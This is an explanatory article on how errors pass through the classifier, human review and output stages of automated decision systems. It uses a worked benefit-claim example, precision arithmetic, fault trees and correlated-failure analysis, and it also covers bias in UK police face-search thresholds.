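# Breaking a chain of failures in automated decision systems: the classifier, human review and the output stage

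## What happens between the data and the consequence

An automated decision system combines software and staff to turn data about a case into an action that affects someone. Governments use such systems to check benefit claims, hospitals to support diagnoses, lenders to decide on credit and employers to sort job applications. Some contain a trained model, a program that derives rules from patterns in past cases, while others only apply rules that a person wrote. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, covers both kinds, along with data matching, which means comparing records from different databases.

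The path from data to consequence has three stages. The classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious", and flags those that need attention or action. At human review, a person can confirm, change or cancel the flag before the organisation acts on it. The output stage covers everything from the confirmed decision to its effect on someone, including messages, delays, the action itself and its reversal. When such a system harms someone, the cause is usually a failure chain, a sequence of errors and missed corrections: the classifier flagged the wrong case, a reviewer let the flag stand, and nothing stopped the action that followed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes versions of this chain in welfare, job centres, school exams, policing, medicine and driving in its *Human Oversight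 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

### One claim from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a cleaner lost her job in March and now receives a monthly benefit for people without earnings. Her old employer never told the tax office that the job had ended.

The benefit agency receives the cleaner's claim form, which lists no wages, and a file from the tax office, which wrongly lists a current job. A staff member who checks the file before use could catch the mistake, and so could the cleaner if the agency showed her the entry. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to verify third-party data where they can and to consider letting people dispute it. The cleaner can't dispute this entry because she has never seen it.

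The classifier reads the combined record and either raises a flag or does not. Here it compares the two sources, finds a job that the claim form does not mention, and raises a flag. No person works at this stage, so only a check that the designers built in can stop the case. When income records conflict with the income declared on a welfare claim, the EDPS recommends that the software alert a member of staff and, where necessary, hand the case over.

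A reviewer then sees the flag and the other information on the screen, and decides whether the flag stands. This is the agency's last chance to stop the case before the claimant hears of it. The EDPS, drawing on earlier research, lists four conditions for such a check to work: the system must allow an override, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the authority to disagree and intentions that fit the role. In the cleaner's case the reviewer lacks the relevant information, though a phone call to the employer would have settled the matter. The screen repeats the tax office's entry, so the reviewer sees a current job and no declared wages, and lets the flag stand.

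Some systems have no review stage. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, distinguishes three designs. The software can act on its own prediction, prompt a person to accept or decline a proposed action, or arrange and highlight information for a person who decides. In the first design, a wrong flag goes straight to the output stage.

At the output stage a confirmed decision goes in, and a letter, a waiting period and a stopped payment come out. The cleaner can now stop the case herself by sending in her dismissal letter. Whether she can do this before she loses money depends on the order in which the agency does things. For matches between government databases, US federal law fixes that order. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a person's federal benefit because of a match until it has done the following:

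- It has independently verified the information. (The law makes an exception for a narrow class of payment data in which an oversight board has a high degree of confidence.)
- It has sent the person a notice that states its findings and explains that the person can contest them.
- It has let the time for a reply run out, which is 30 days unless the programme has its own period.

An agency may act sooner if it finds a threat to public health or safety. In 2025 the US government began waiving the written agreements that the same law requires for matching programmes, but the duties to verify, notify and hear objections remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026).

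Suppose the letter goes to the cleaner's previous address. The 30 days pass, the payment stops, and she learns of the decision when she checks her bank balance. She can still object, and an official or a tribunal can still restore the money. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Contestability*, asks agencies to give people a timely opportunity to challenge an action with significant effects if an AI system materially influenced it. The cleaner needs the same opportunity although no AI was involved. Back payment covers the missing benefit, but it does not cancel a late fee or recover a lost tenancy.

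### The same failure without a trained model

The classifier in this case is a simple comparison of two files. It still fails, because a match shows only whether two records agree. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about the US government's central system for checking payments, where a match does not by itself make a payment improper.

Matching can go wrong in two ways. First, the records may belong to different people. For example, a supplier's taxpayer number may be the same as a dead person's Social Security number, causing the software to mark the supplier as dead. Such errors are less likely when the software matches both a name and an identification number rather than a name alone. Second, the records may belong to the right person but not support the conclusion. A company on an exclusion list may be barred from new government contracts but still be owed money under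 an old contract.

A trained model can reach the same result by learning from past cases that people with a certain work history are often ineligible, then flagging the cleaner because she has that history. This makes little difference to her, since a reviewer still has to notice that the flag is wrong. Both kinds of classifier will normally repeat a mistake when given the same input, so an employer that failed to report 200 departures can produce 200 wrong flags overnight. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for people who instruct the drafters of Australian legislation, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation.

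### An error is not yet a harm

The classifier made an error when it flagged the cleaner's claim, but the error did no harm until the payment stopped weeks later. *Planning for Mistakes* makes the same distinction: a mistake is a wrong prediction by one component, while a system failure means that the whole system does not achieve what it has to in the real world. It gives the example of a driverless train whose camera software overlooks a passenger in the doorway. A pressure sensor in the door can still prevent the door from trapping the passenger.

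A system can also harm people when its classifier is right. A classifier may correctly flag a claimant whom the agency overpaid by a small amount, and the agency may then stop the entire payment. This harm begins at the output stage, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent it. For both reasons, a classifier's error rate is a poor guide to how many people the system harms. Finding that number requires following the cases through all the stages.

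### Counting the errors

The figures that follow are invented. An agency has 100,000 benefit claims on its books, of which 2,000 are truly ineligible. The share of all cases that truly belong to the class one is looking for is the base rate, here 2%. The classifier gives each claim a score and flags those above a threshold. At the threshold the agency has chosen, it catches 80% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 3% of the 98,000 eligible ones. (A lower threshold would catch more of the first group and wrongly flag more of the second.)

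| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Eligible claims | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

The 2,940 eligible claims that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 400 ineligible claims that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 1,600 out of 4,540, or about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims are from people who are entitled to the money.

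Accuracy, the figure an agency might be most tempted to publish, shows none of this. The classifier sorts 96,660 of the 100,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of almost 97%. A classifier that never flagged anyone would score higher, with 98,000 correct, because when the cases being sought are rare, accuracy mostly measures how many ordinary cases there are.

### Why a 3% false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong

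The 3% and the 35% are shares of different groups. The false positive rate is the share of eligible people who are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. A reviewer looking at a flagged case needs to know the precision, but may well have heard only the false positive rate.

What connects them is the size of the two groups. For every ineligible claim in the example there are 49 eligible ones. The classifier flags 80% of the ineligible claims, which makes 0.8 correct flags per ineligible claim. It flags only 3% of the eligible claims, but 3% of 49 is 1.47. So wrong flags outnumber correct ones by 1.47 to 0.8, although the classifier is far more likely to flag any given ineligible claim than any given eligible one. Written as a formula, with the catch rate being the 80%:

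precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.35

The formula also shows that precision depends heavily on the share of claims that are ineligible. If that share were 20% instead of 2%, the same classifier would produce 16,000 correct flags and 2,400 wrong ones, for a precision of 87%. When the share is below about 3.6%, most of this classifier's flags are wrong.

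Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* works through a starker case from medicine. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A blood test always detects it, but also gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people picked at random, the test finds the one who is ill and gives false positives for about ten others, so someone who tests positive has only a 9% chance of having the disease. Doctors get better results because they mostly test people with symptoms, who are more likely to have the disease. An agency that runs its classifier over every claim is like a doctor who tests people at random.

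The classifier is still useful. A claim picked at random has a 2% chance of being ineligible, while a flagged claim has a 35% chance. A flag therefore justifies having someone review the file, but not stopping a payment.

### From wrong flags to wrongful suspensions

In the example, human reviewers clear half of the wrong flags, which leaves 1,470. The agency then sends each of these people a notice before it stops the payment, and 60% of them, or 882 people, prove that they are eligible. The remaining 588 lose benefits they are entitled to. For simplicity, we assume that reviewers confirm all 1,600 correct flags and that no ineligible claimant persuades the agency to keep paying.

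| Point in the process | Eligible people still affected | Ineligible people still affected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 2,940 | 1,600 | 35% |
| After human review | 1,470 | 1,600 | 52% |
| After the notice period | 588 | 1,600 | 73% |

Review and notice together prevent 80% of the wrongful suspensions that the classifier alone would have caused. With both in place, the agency wrongly suspends 0.6% of eligible claimants, but these claimants still account for 27% of all suspensions. These figures depend on the notice working equally well regardless of which wrong flags the reviewers miss, which may not be the case if one bad record defeats both safeguards.

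The figure of 588 counts only wrongful suspensions. It leaves out the smaller but real harm to the 882 people who kept their benefit only by finding documents and answering an official letter in time, and the cost to the public budget of the 400 ineligible claims that the classifier missed. It also gives equal weight to a person whose money returns within a week and a person who has lost a home by the time the agency admits the mistake.

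## How to draw a failure chain and calculate its risk

An agency that knows it wrongly suspended 588 people still has to find out how each suspension happened. The standard method is to start from one harm and work backwards to what made it possible. Each step is a link in the failure chain, and a change at any link breaks the chain if it would have prevented the harm.

### Working back from the harm

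In the cleaner's case, the harm is that the agency stopped a benefit to which she had a right. Read backwards, her chain has five links:

1. The payment stopped because the agency had a confirmed decision and received no objection before the deadline.
2. No objection came because the agency sent its letter to her previous address.
3. The agency had a confirmed decision because the reviewer saw a current job and no declared wages on the screen, and let the flag stand.
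4. The classifier raised the flag because the tax file listed a job that the claim form did not mention.
5. The tax file listed the job because the employer never reported her departure, and nobody checked the entry before the agency used it.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), tells analysts to look only for the immediate cause at each step. In one of its examples, a device sends no signal. An analyst who immediately writes down "it received no input" will overlook the possibility that the input arrived and the device had failed. In the same way, an analyst who goes straight from the stopped payment to the tax file will overlook the reviewer and the letter.

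At each link, the analyst asks whether the harm would still have happened if that step had gone right. If the letter had reached the cleaner, she would have sent in her dismissal letter and kept her benefit. She would also have kept it if the reviewer had phoned the employer, or if the employer had reported to the tax office. The chain therefore has no single root cause. The answers also depend on what "gone right" means, because the flag would still have stood if the reviewer had only read the same screen twice as carefully.

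Testing one correction at a time can mislead when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the agency has the wrong address and also loses most of the replies it receives. Correcting only the address or fixing only the mailroom would not have saved the cleaner's benefit, so each fault looks irrelevant on its own. The analyst also has to test the two corrections together.

Another mistake is to stop tracing a failure before reaching the error that started it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. People had already marked the decisive step in 88 of these runs, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of the 88, the error had entered before that step. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run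 failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI model did the tracing, but the cleaner's case fits the same pattern, since the cleaner's own claim form listed no wages and so contradicted the tax file from the start.

### Fault trees and event trees

A single chain describes one case. A fault tree collects all the routes to the same kind of harm in one diagram. Here is a small one for wrongful suspensions, written as a list:

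- **An eligible claimant's payment stops** (only if all three of the following happen)
  - The classifier wrongly flags the claim (any one cause is enough)
    - The tax file lists a job that has ended.
    - The software matches the claim to another person's record.
    - The claimant made a mistake on the form.
  - The reviewer lets the flag stand (any one cause is enough)
    - The screen shows only the wrong record.
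    - The reviewer has no time to check.
    - The reviewer has no authority to cancel the flag.
  - Nothing stops the suspension (any one cause is enough)
    - The letter does not arrive.
    - The claimant cannot get proof in time.
    - The agency does not read the reply before the deadline.

Engineers call the "all three" condition an AND gate and the "any one" condition an OR gate. Reliably preventing one of the events under an AND gate prevents the harm, but closing one route under an OR gate leaves the others open. Correcting addresses therefore helps only the people whose letters would otherwise go to the wrong place.

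A fault tree covers only one harm, and an AND gate for one harm can become an OR gate for another. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with two valves in a pipe. Unwanted flow occurs only if both valves let water through, but either valve alone can block flow that someone needs. Similarly, a wrongful suspension at the benefit agency requires three failures, but an ineligible claimant keeps the money if the classifier misses the claim, the reviewer wrongly clears it, or the agency accepts a bad objection. Every safeguard that can cancel a flag therefore adds a way to cancel a correct one.

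An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an error forward to its possible outcomes. In the version that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes, in the NRC's *Event tree*, the tree starts with a disturbance at a power plant and branches according to whether each safety system works. Every branch ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. An event tree for the benefit agency starts with a wrong flag:

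| What happens after a wrong flag | Share of wrong flags | People |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer cancels it | 50% | 1,470 |
| The reviewer confirms it, and the claimant proves eligibility in time | 50% × 60% = 30% | 882 |
| The reviewer confirms it, and the claimant does not prove eligibility in time | 50% × 40% = 20% | 588 |

A fault tree is suited to investigating a harm that has already happened, and an event tree to working out where a known error could lead. Analysts often combine them, using an event tree to lay out the branches and a fault tree to explain why a safeguard failed at one of them.

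### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a safeguard, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice usually stops at the next, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, the model took shape over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

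The picture explains how a system can make many errors and cause few harms. It also discourages investigators from blaming only the last person who could have stopped a case. But it does not explain why holes should line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise it for treating failures as random. Adding a slice always helps if holes appear at random, but it may not help if one wrong tax record makes a hole in every slice, because the new slice may have a hole in the same place.

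### Calculating the expected number of harms

The number of harms to expect is the number of cases multiplied by the probability of each failure along the chain. In the formula below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that":

expected harms = cases × P(error) × P(review misses it | error) × P(action not stopped | both)

For the benefit agency, this gives:

98,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 588

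Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the result to 294. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot tell the agency which link to work on. The choice depends on what each improvement costs and what else it changes, and three improvements with the same final result can differ a good deal along the way:

| Improvement | Wrong flags to review | Eligible people who get a notice | Wrongful suspensions |
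|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,940 | 1,470 | 588 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1.5% instead of 3% | 1,470 | 735 | 294 |
| Review misses 25% instead of 50% | 2,940 | 735 | 294 |
| 20% instead of 40% fail to stop the action | 2,940 | 1,470 | 294 |

The better classifier saves the most trouble, since fewer people need a review or a letter. But if the agency does this by raising the threshold, it will also miss more ineligible claims. Better review takes more staff time, and with a longer notice period the agency pays ineligible claimants for longer.

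Percentage points are a poor way to compare such improvements. Cutting the classifier's false positive rate from 3% to 2% prevents 196 suspensions, while cutting the reviewers' miss rate from 50% to 49% prevents about 12, because one point is a third of the false positive rate but only a fiftieth of the miss rate.

In a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, weakening either link also had about the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target whichever rate was lowered to 60%. When staff also reviewed other cases, 25 reached it with weaker detection and 24 with weaker correction, because ordinary review can find errors that the AI did not flag.

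### Adding severity: a 2026 framework

The chain formula counts harms but does not weigh them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add severity and merge all the later safeguards into one factor:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, level of automation) × average severity of the harm

In their invented example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Something goes wrong in 3% of decisions, and each resulting harm costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures lead to harm, so there are 25.5 harms a month and the lender loses $1,275,000. With human review, 15% of failures lead to harm, and the monthly loss falls to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, it saves the lender a net $950,000 a month.

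The calculation is a good template for comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit, but the result depends entirely on the assumed 85% and 15%. Srivastava and Sah also conclude that organisations whose failures usually lead to harm should shift spending from the model to oversight. Multiplication alone does not support this, because preventing a failure is also worth more when 85% of failures lead to harm. The conclusion also requires that oversight be cheap to improve where there is little of it, which is often plausible, but an organisation would have to check.

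Srivastava and Sah's real case shows how easily such a formula can produce false precision. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah put the most the firm could have lost at $500 million and the chance that a failure would cause harm at 0.9. From these figures and the $440 million loss, they calculate that the probability of failure was about 98% per software release. But $440 million is what the firm lost on one bad day, not its average loss per release. A firm with one failure in every 100 releases would have lost the same amount on the day of the failure.

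Srivastava and Sah point out that an organisation needs records of the errors it caught, as well as those that did harm, to estimate the factors separately. If the benefit agency counts only the 588 wrongful suspensions, it cannot tell whether its reviewers catch half of the wrong flags or none.

### When safeguards fail together

The "given that" in the chain formula is easy to overlook. Suppose a reviewer and a supervisor each miss 20% of wrong flags. If their misses are independent, meaning the supervisor is no worse at spotting the flags the reviewer missed, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong flags get past both.

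Now suppose that 30% of each person's misses have a common cause, a shared fault that makes both checks fail together. A wrong tax record that both read on the same screen would be one. Out of 1,000 wrong flags, each person misses 200. The common cause accounts for 60 of these, and both people miss all 60. Each also misses 140 flags, or 14%, for separate reasons, and these misses coincide in about 0.14 × 0.14 = 2% of cases, or 20 flags. Together they miss about 80 flags, twice as many as independence would predict:

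0.3 × 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.2)² ≈ 0.08

The chain formula requires the supervisor's miss rate for wrong flags that the reviewer has already missed. That rate is 40% (80 out of 200), compared with 20% for all wrong flags.

Adding a third check with the same weakness barely helps. Three checks would let through 0.8% of wrong flags if their misses were independent, but with the common cause they let through about 6.3%. Adding more checks with that weakness cannot bring the figure below 6%. Giving the supervisor a different source of information would reduce the risk more than hiring another supervisor.

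Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. Its effect grows as the individual checks get better. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. If just 1% of failures have a common cause, all three fail together about once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often.

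The benefit agency must therefore measure the last factor, the 40% of people who fail to stop a suspension, only among claimants whose wrong flags the reviewers confirmed. These claimants may have the records that are hardest to correct. If 70% of them fail, but the agency took its 40% from a sample of all wrongly flagged claimants, it will cause 1,029 wrongful suspensions when it expected 588.

Stages that share no data or software can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, written independently by different people. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on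 What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and also warn that auditors that share no component can still miss the same difficult cases.

### Do human and AI errors multiply?

Several recent papers on people working with AI multiply the person's error rate by the AI's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a test that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because they recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both will miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of them. Radpour is right that a fallible second check can still help, but the 6% figure holds only if the misses are independent and the researcher acts on every correct warning.

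Radpour acknowledges both problems and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that gives reason to doubt this. In 58 cases from a randomised trial, when an AI model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. The sample is small, and repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm, but a model that adopts the clinician's answers is not an independent check.

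Even moderate correlation matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured it for two programs that detect AI-written text. On 1.77 million pages by human writers, both programs raised a false alarm on 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 that independence predicts. Their misses on AI-written text, however, had a correlation of 0.27 in one test set and 0.18 in another, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always miss the same texts. So the same pair of checks can be independent for false positives and not for false negatives. If the misses of Radpour's researcher and assistant had a correlation of 0.27, they would both miss about 11% of hazards instead of 6%:

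0.2 × 0.3 + 0.27 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.11

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) relies more heavily on independence. In its method for labelling historical documents, two AI models read each entry, and the software accepts their answer without human review if they agree. The paper treats the product of the models' error rates as an upper limit on the rate of errors accepted this way, provided that the models' designs differ enough to keep their errors uncorrelated. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to measure whether the errors are correlated rather than assume they are not. If smudged handwriting causes both models to make the same mistake, the software will accept the wrong answer without human review.

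*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) also assumes independence in a proof, but treats the assumption more carefully. According to the paper, independence is most plausible for easy cases, where people make occasional slips, and the result can change substantially if the person and the model both do badly on a particular group of people. A benefit agency should worry most about such groups, because wrong flags on their members are the most likely to get past every check.

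Amoei and colleagues propose measuring the overlap between clinicians' errors and a model's errors before a hospital adopts the model. Clinicians record their diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, the model assesses the same cases, and evaluators count how often one, both or neither is wrong. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. The model is wrong in about 16% of the cases that the clinicians get wrong, twice its usual rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate, but this test requires many cases. At these error rates, a clinician-model pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

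### Correcting one part and rerunning the system

The formula predicts what a better component would achieve, and an experiment can test that prediction before anyone builds the component. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports such an experiment on a system that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in the photograph, a language model turns the list into 500 possible captions, and a ranking component chooses the best.

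The researchers had online workers judge the captions for 1,000 photographs. Other workers then corrected the output of one component, for example by deleting objects that were not in the picture. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual and had workers judge the new captions.

| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
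|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking component | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranking helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The most expensive version of the experiment, with corrections to all three components, cost $1,850, much less than months of work on the wrong component would cost. The results are best cases, because the workers simulated a nearly perfect component and engineers will usually achieve less.

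Correcting one component sometimes made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the corrected list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead.

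A benefit agency could run a similar experiment on past claims. It could correct the tax records in a sample, rerun the classifier and count how many wrong flags disappear. It could also give reviewers the employer's answer along with the original flag and count how many more wrong flags they cancel.

Such a trial would also show whether one improvement weakens another safeguard. Suppose the agency halves its wrong flags and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, start to trust the classifier more. If they miss 80% of wrong flags instead of 50%, the agency wrongly suspends about 470 people rather than 294. If they stop checking altogether, it wrongly suspends 588, as many as before the improvement.

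### Leveson's objection: accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, is also a leading critic of explaining accidents as chains of failures. According to Kroll and colleagues, she sees safety as a property of the whole system, and an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. They add that organisations often multiply low failure probabilities, some supplied by the parts' manufacturers, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

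One of their examples is a model that selected US patients for extra care, using the cost of past care as a measure of medical need. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only after a failure, so their framework does not cover this case if "failure" means a malfunction.

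A benefit system can fail in the same way. Suppose the tax office updates its job records every three months, the benefit agency compares files every month, and reviewers have instructions to trust the tax office. Even if everyone follows the rules, people who have just lost their jobs lose their benefits because the records still list them as employed.

Chain analysis can handle this case if a link means any step that gives the person the wrong result, even if nothing broke. Faster updates, a later comparison or a different instruction to reviewers would each have prevented the harm. Fault trees can also include steps where nothing broke. Stamatelatos and colleagues include faults in which a component works properly but at the wrong time, such as a warhead's arming device that closes because it received a false signal.

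Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. An analyst can only include interactions they have thought of. Trees are also poorly suited to circular effects, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to cut feedback loops out of them. If reviewers confirm wrong flags and a trained model then learns from the confirmed cases, the model will produce more flags of the same kind, but a tree without the loop shows only the first round.

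Pressure from management is difficult to draw because it can affect several steps at once. A target for the number of suspensions, for example, can lead staff to lower the classifier's threshold, hurry reviews and reject late replies, which raises all three failure probabilities. The case files will show three separate mistakes, so an investigator has to talk to the staff to find the target behind them.

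## Stopping the error at the classifier

An organisation can prevent wrong flags by improving the data, moving the threshold, keeping some cases away from the classifier or changing the model. These changes take anywhere from a minute to years. Almost all of them also create other kinds of error, and the people harmed by these errors may get the change reversed.

### Fresher data and a second source

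The classifier flagged the cleaner's claim because the tax file was out of date. The agency could wait a month before comparing the files so that more employers have time to report departures, which only requires changing a schedule. But it would pay another month of benefits to the 1,600 ineligible claimants whom the classifier catches. At $800 each, that comes to $1.28 million, some of it recoverable. Waiting also wouldn't help people whose employers never report their departure.

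Checking flags against a second data source can reduce the number of wrong ones. Suppose the agency keeps a flag only if bank records also show recent wages, which they do for 90% of the correct flags and 15% of the wrong ones. Wrong flags fall from 2,940 to 441, and precision rises from 35% to 77%. But the agency now misses 560 ineligible claims instead of 400, because some people receive their wages in cash or in another account.

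The result depends on the second source being independent of the first. A pension file that copies its job records from the tax office would confirm nearly all 2,940 wrong flags. An independent source usually belongs to another organisation, so the agency may need a legal basis and an agreement, which can take months to negotiate. The agency can limit the cost, and the intrusion into people's finances, by asking only about the 4,540 flagged claims. Such checks are easy to remove when someone wants a faster process. The British tax authority removed one from its child benefit reviews to speed them up, and later restored it.

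### How a face search works

British police face similar choices when they search for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture, such as a security camera still. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software finds the face, turns its features into numbers and calculates a similarity score for each comparison with a stored photograph. The search then returns as candidates the highest-scoring photographs whose scores exceed the match threshold.

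A trained operator compares the candidates with the picture by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, the results count as intelligence rather than evidence, and officers must look for other evidence before acting.

Each candidate the search returns is a flag. The person at risk is someone whose old custody photograph resembles the suspect, and who may know nothing about the search. If the suspect has no photograph in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the threshold is the only part of the software that can produce an empty list.

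### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program that the database uses, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, combined photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets with about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in this test database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

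With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software also returns candidates for people who are not in the database. The laboratory therefore measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for these people that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The second column below gives the share of searches for people in the database that found the correct photograph, and the others give the false positive identification rate.

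| Threshold | Correct match found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

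At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong candidate about one time in ten, compared with one time in 250 for a Black man and one in 2,500 for a white person. Wrong candidates were also more common for people under 42 than for older people. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but the gap between Black women and Black men is far too large to be chance.

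At 0.85 the laboratory found that the remaining differences in false positives were not statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false positives. Police might still see some at 0.9, because the real database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, and each extra photograph could show a lookalike. Pictures from security cameras are also usually worse than those in the test, which were mostly sharp and well posed.

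In the table, when the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the system finds the right person in 5.5 more of every 100 searches for people in the database and produces wrong candidates in 0.2 more of every 100 searches for people who are not in it. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.75, the system finds the right person in 0.5 more of every 100 searches and produces wrong candidates in 10.4 more. If half of all searches are for people in the database, that second drop adds about 21 wrong results for each extra correct one.

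A high threshold causes the software to miss matches, and these errors also vary by race. At 0.9, the software found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A missed match does not harm the suspect, but the victim may not learn who committed the crime.

### How police leaders raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes their response, based on internal documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council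 reversed the order the following month.

The council and the Home Office refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But the Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

The forces argued that the higher threshold made face search less useful. In its documents, the council accepts that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex, but records a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and a complaint that "a once effective tactic" now returned little of value. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying someone took around fourteen days without face search and typically minutes with it. The Home Office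 also says that officers check every candidate. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although POST links a wrongful arrest in January 2026 to this type of technology.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at the Metropolitan Police, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that wrong matches waste police time. The APCC (2025), the association of officials who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

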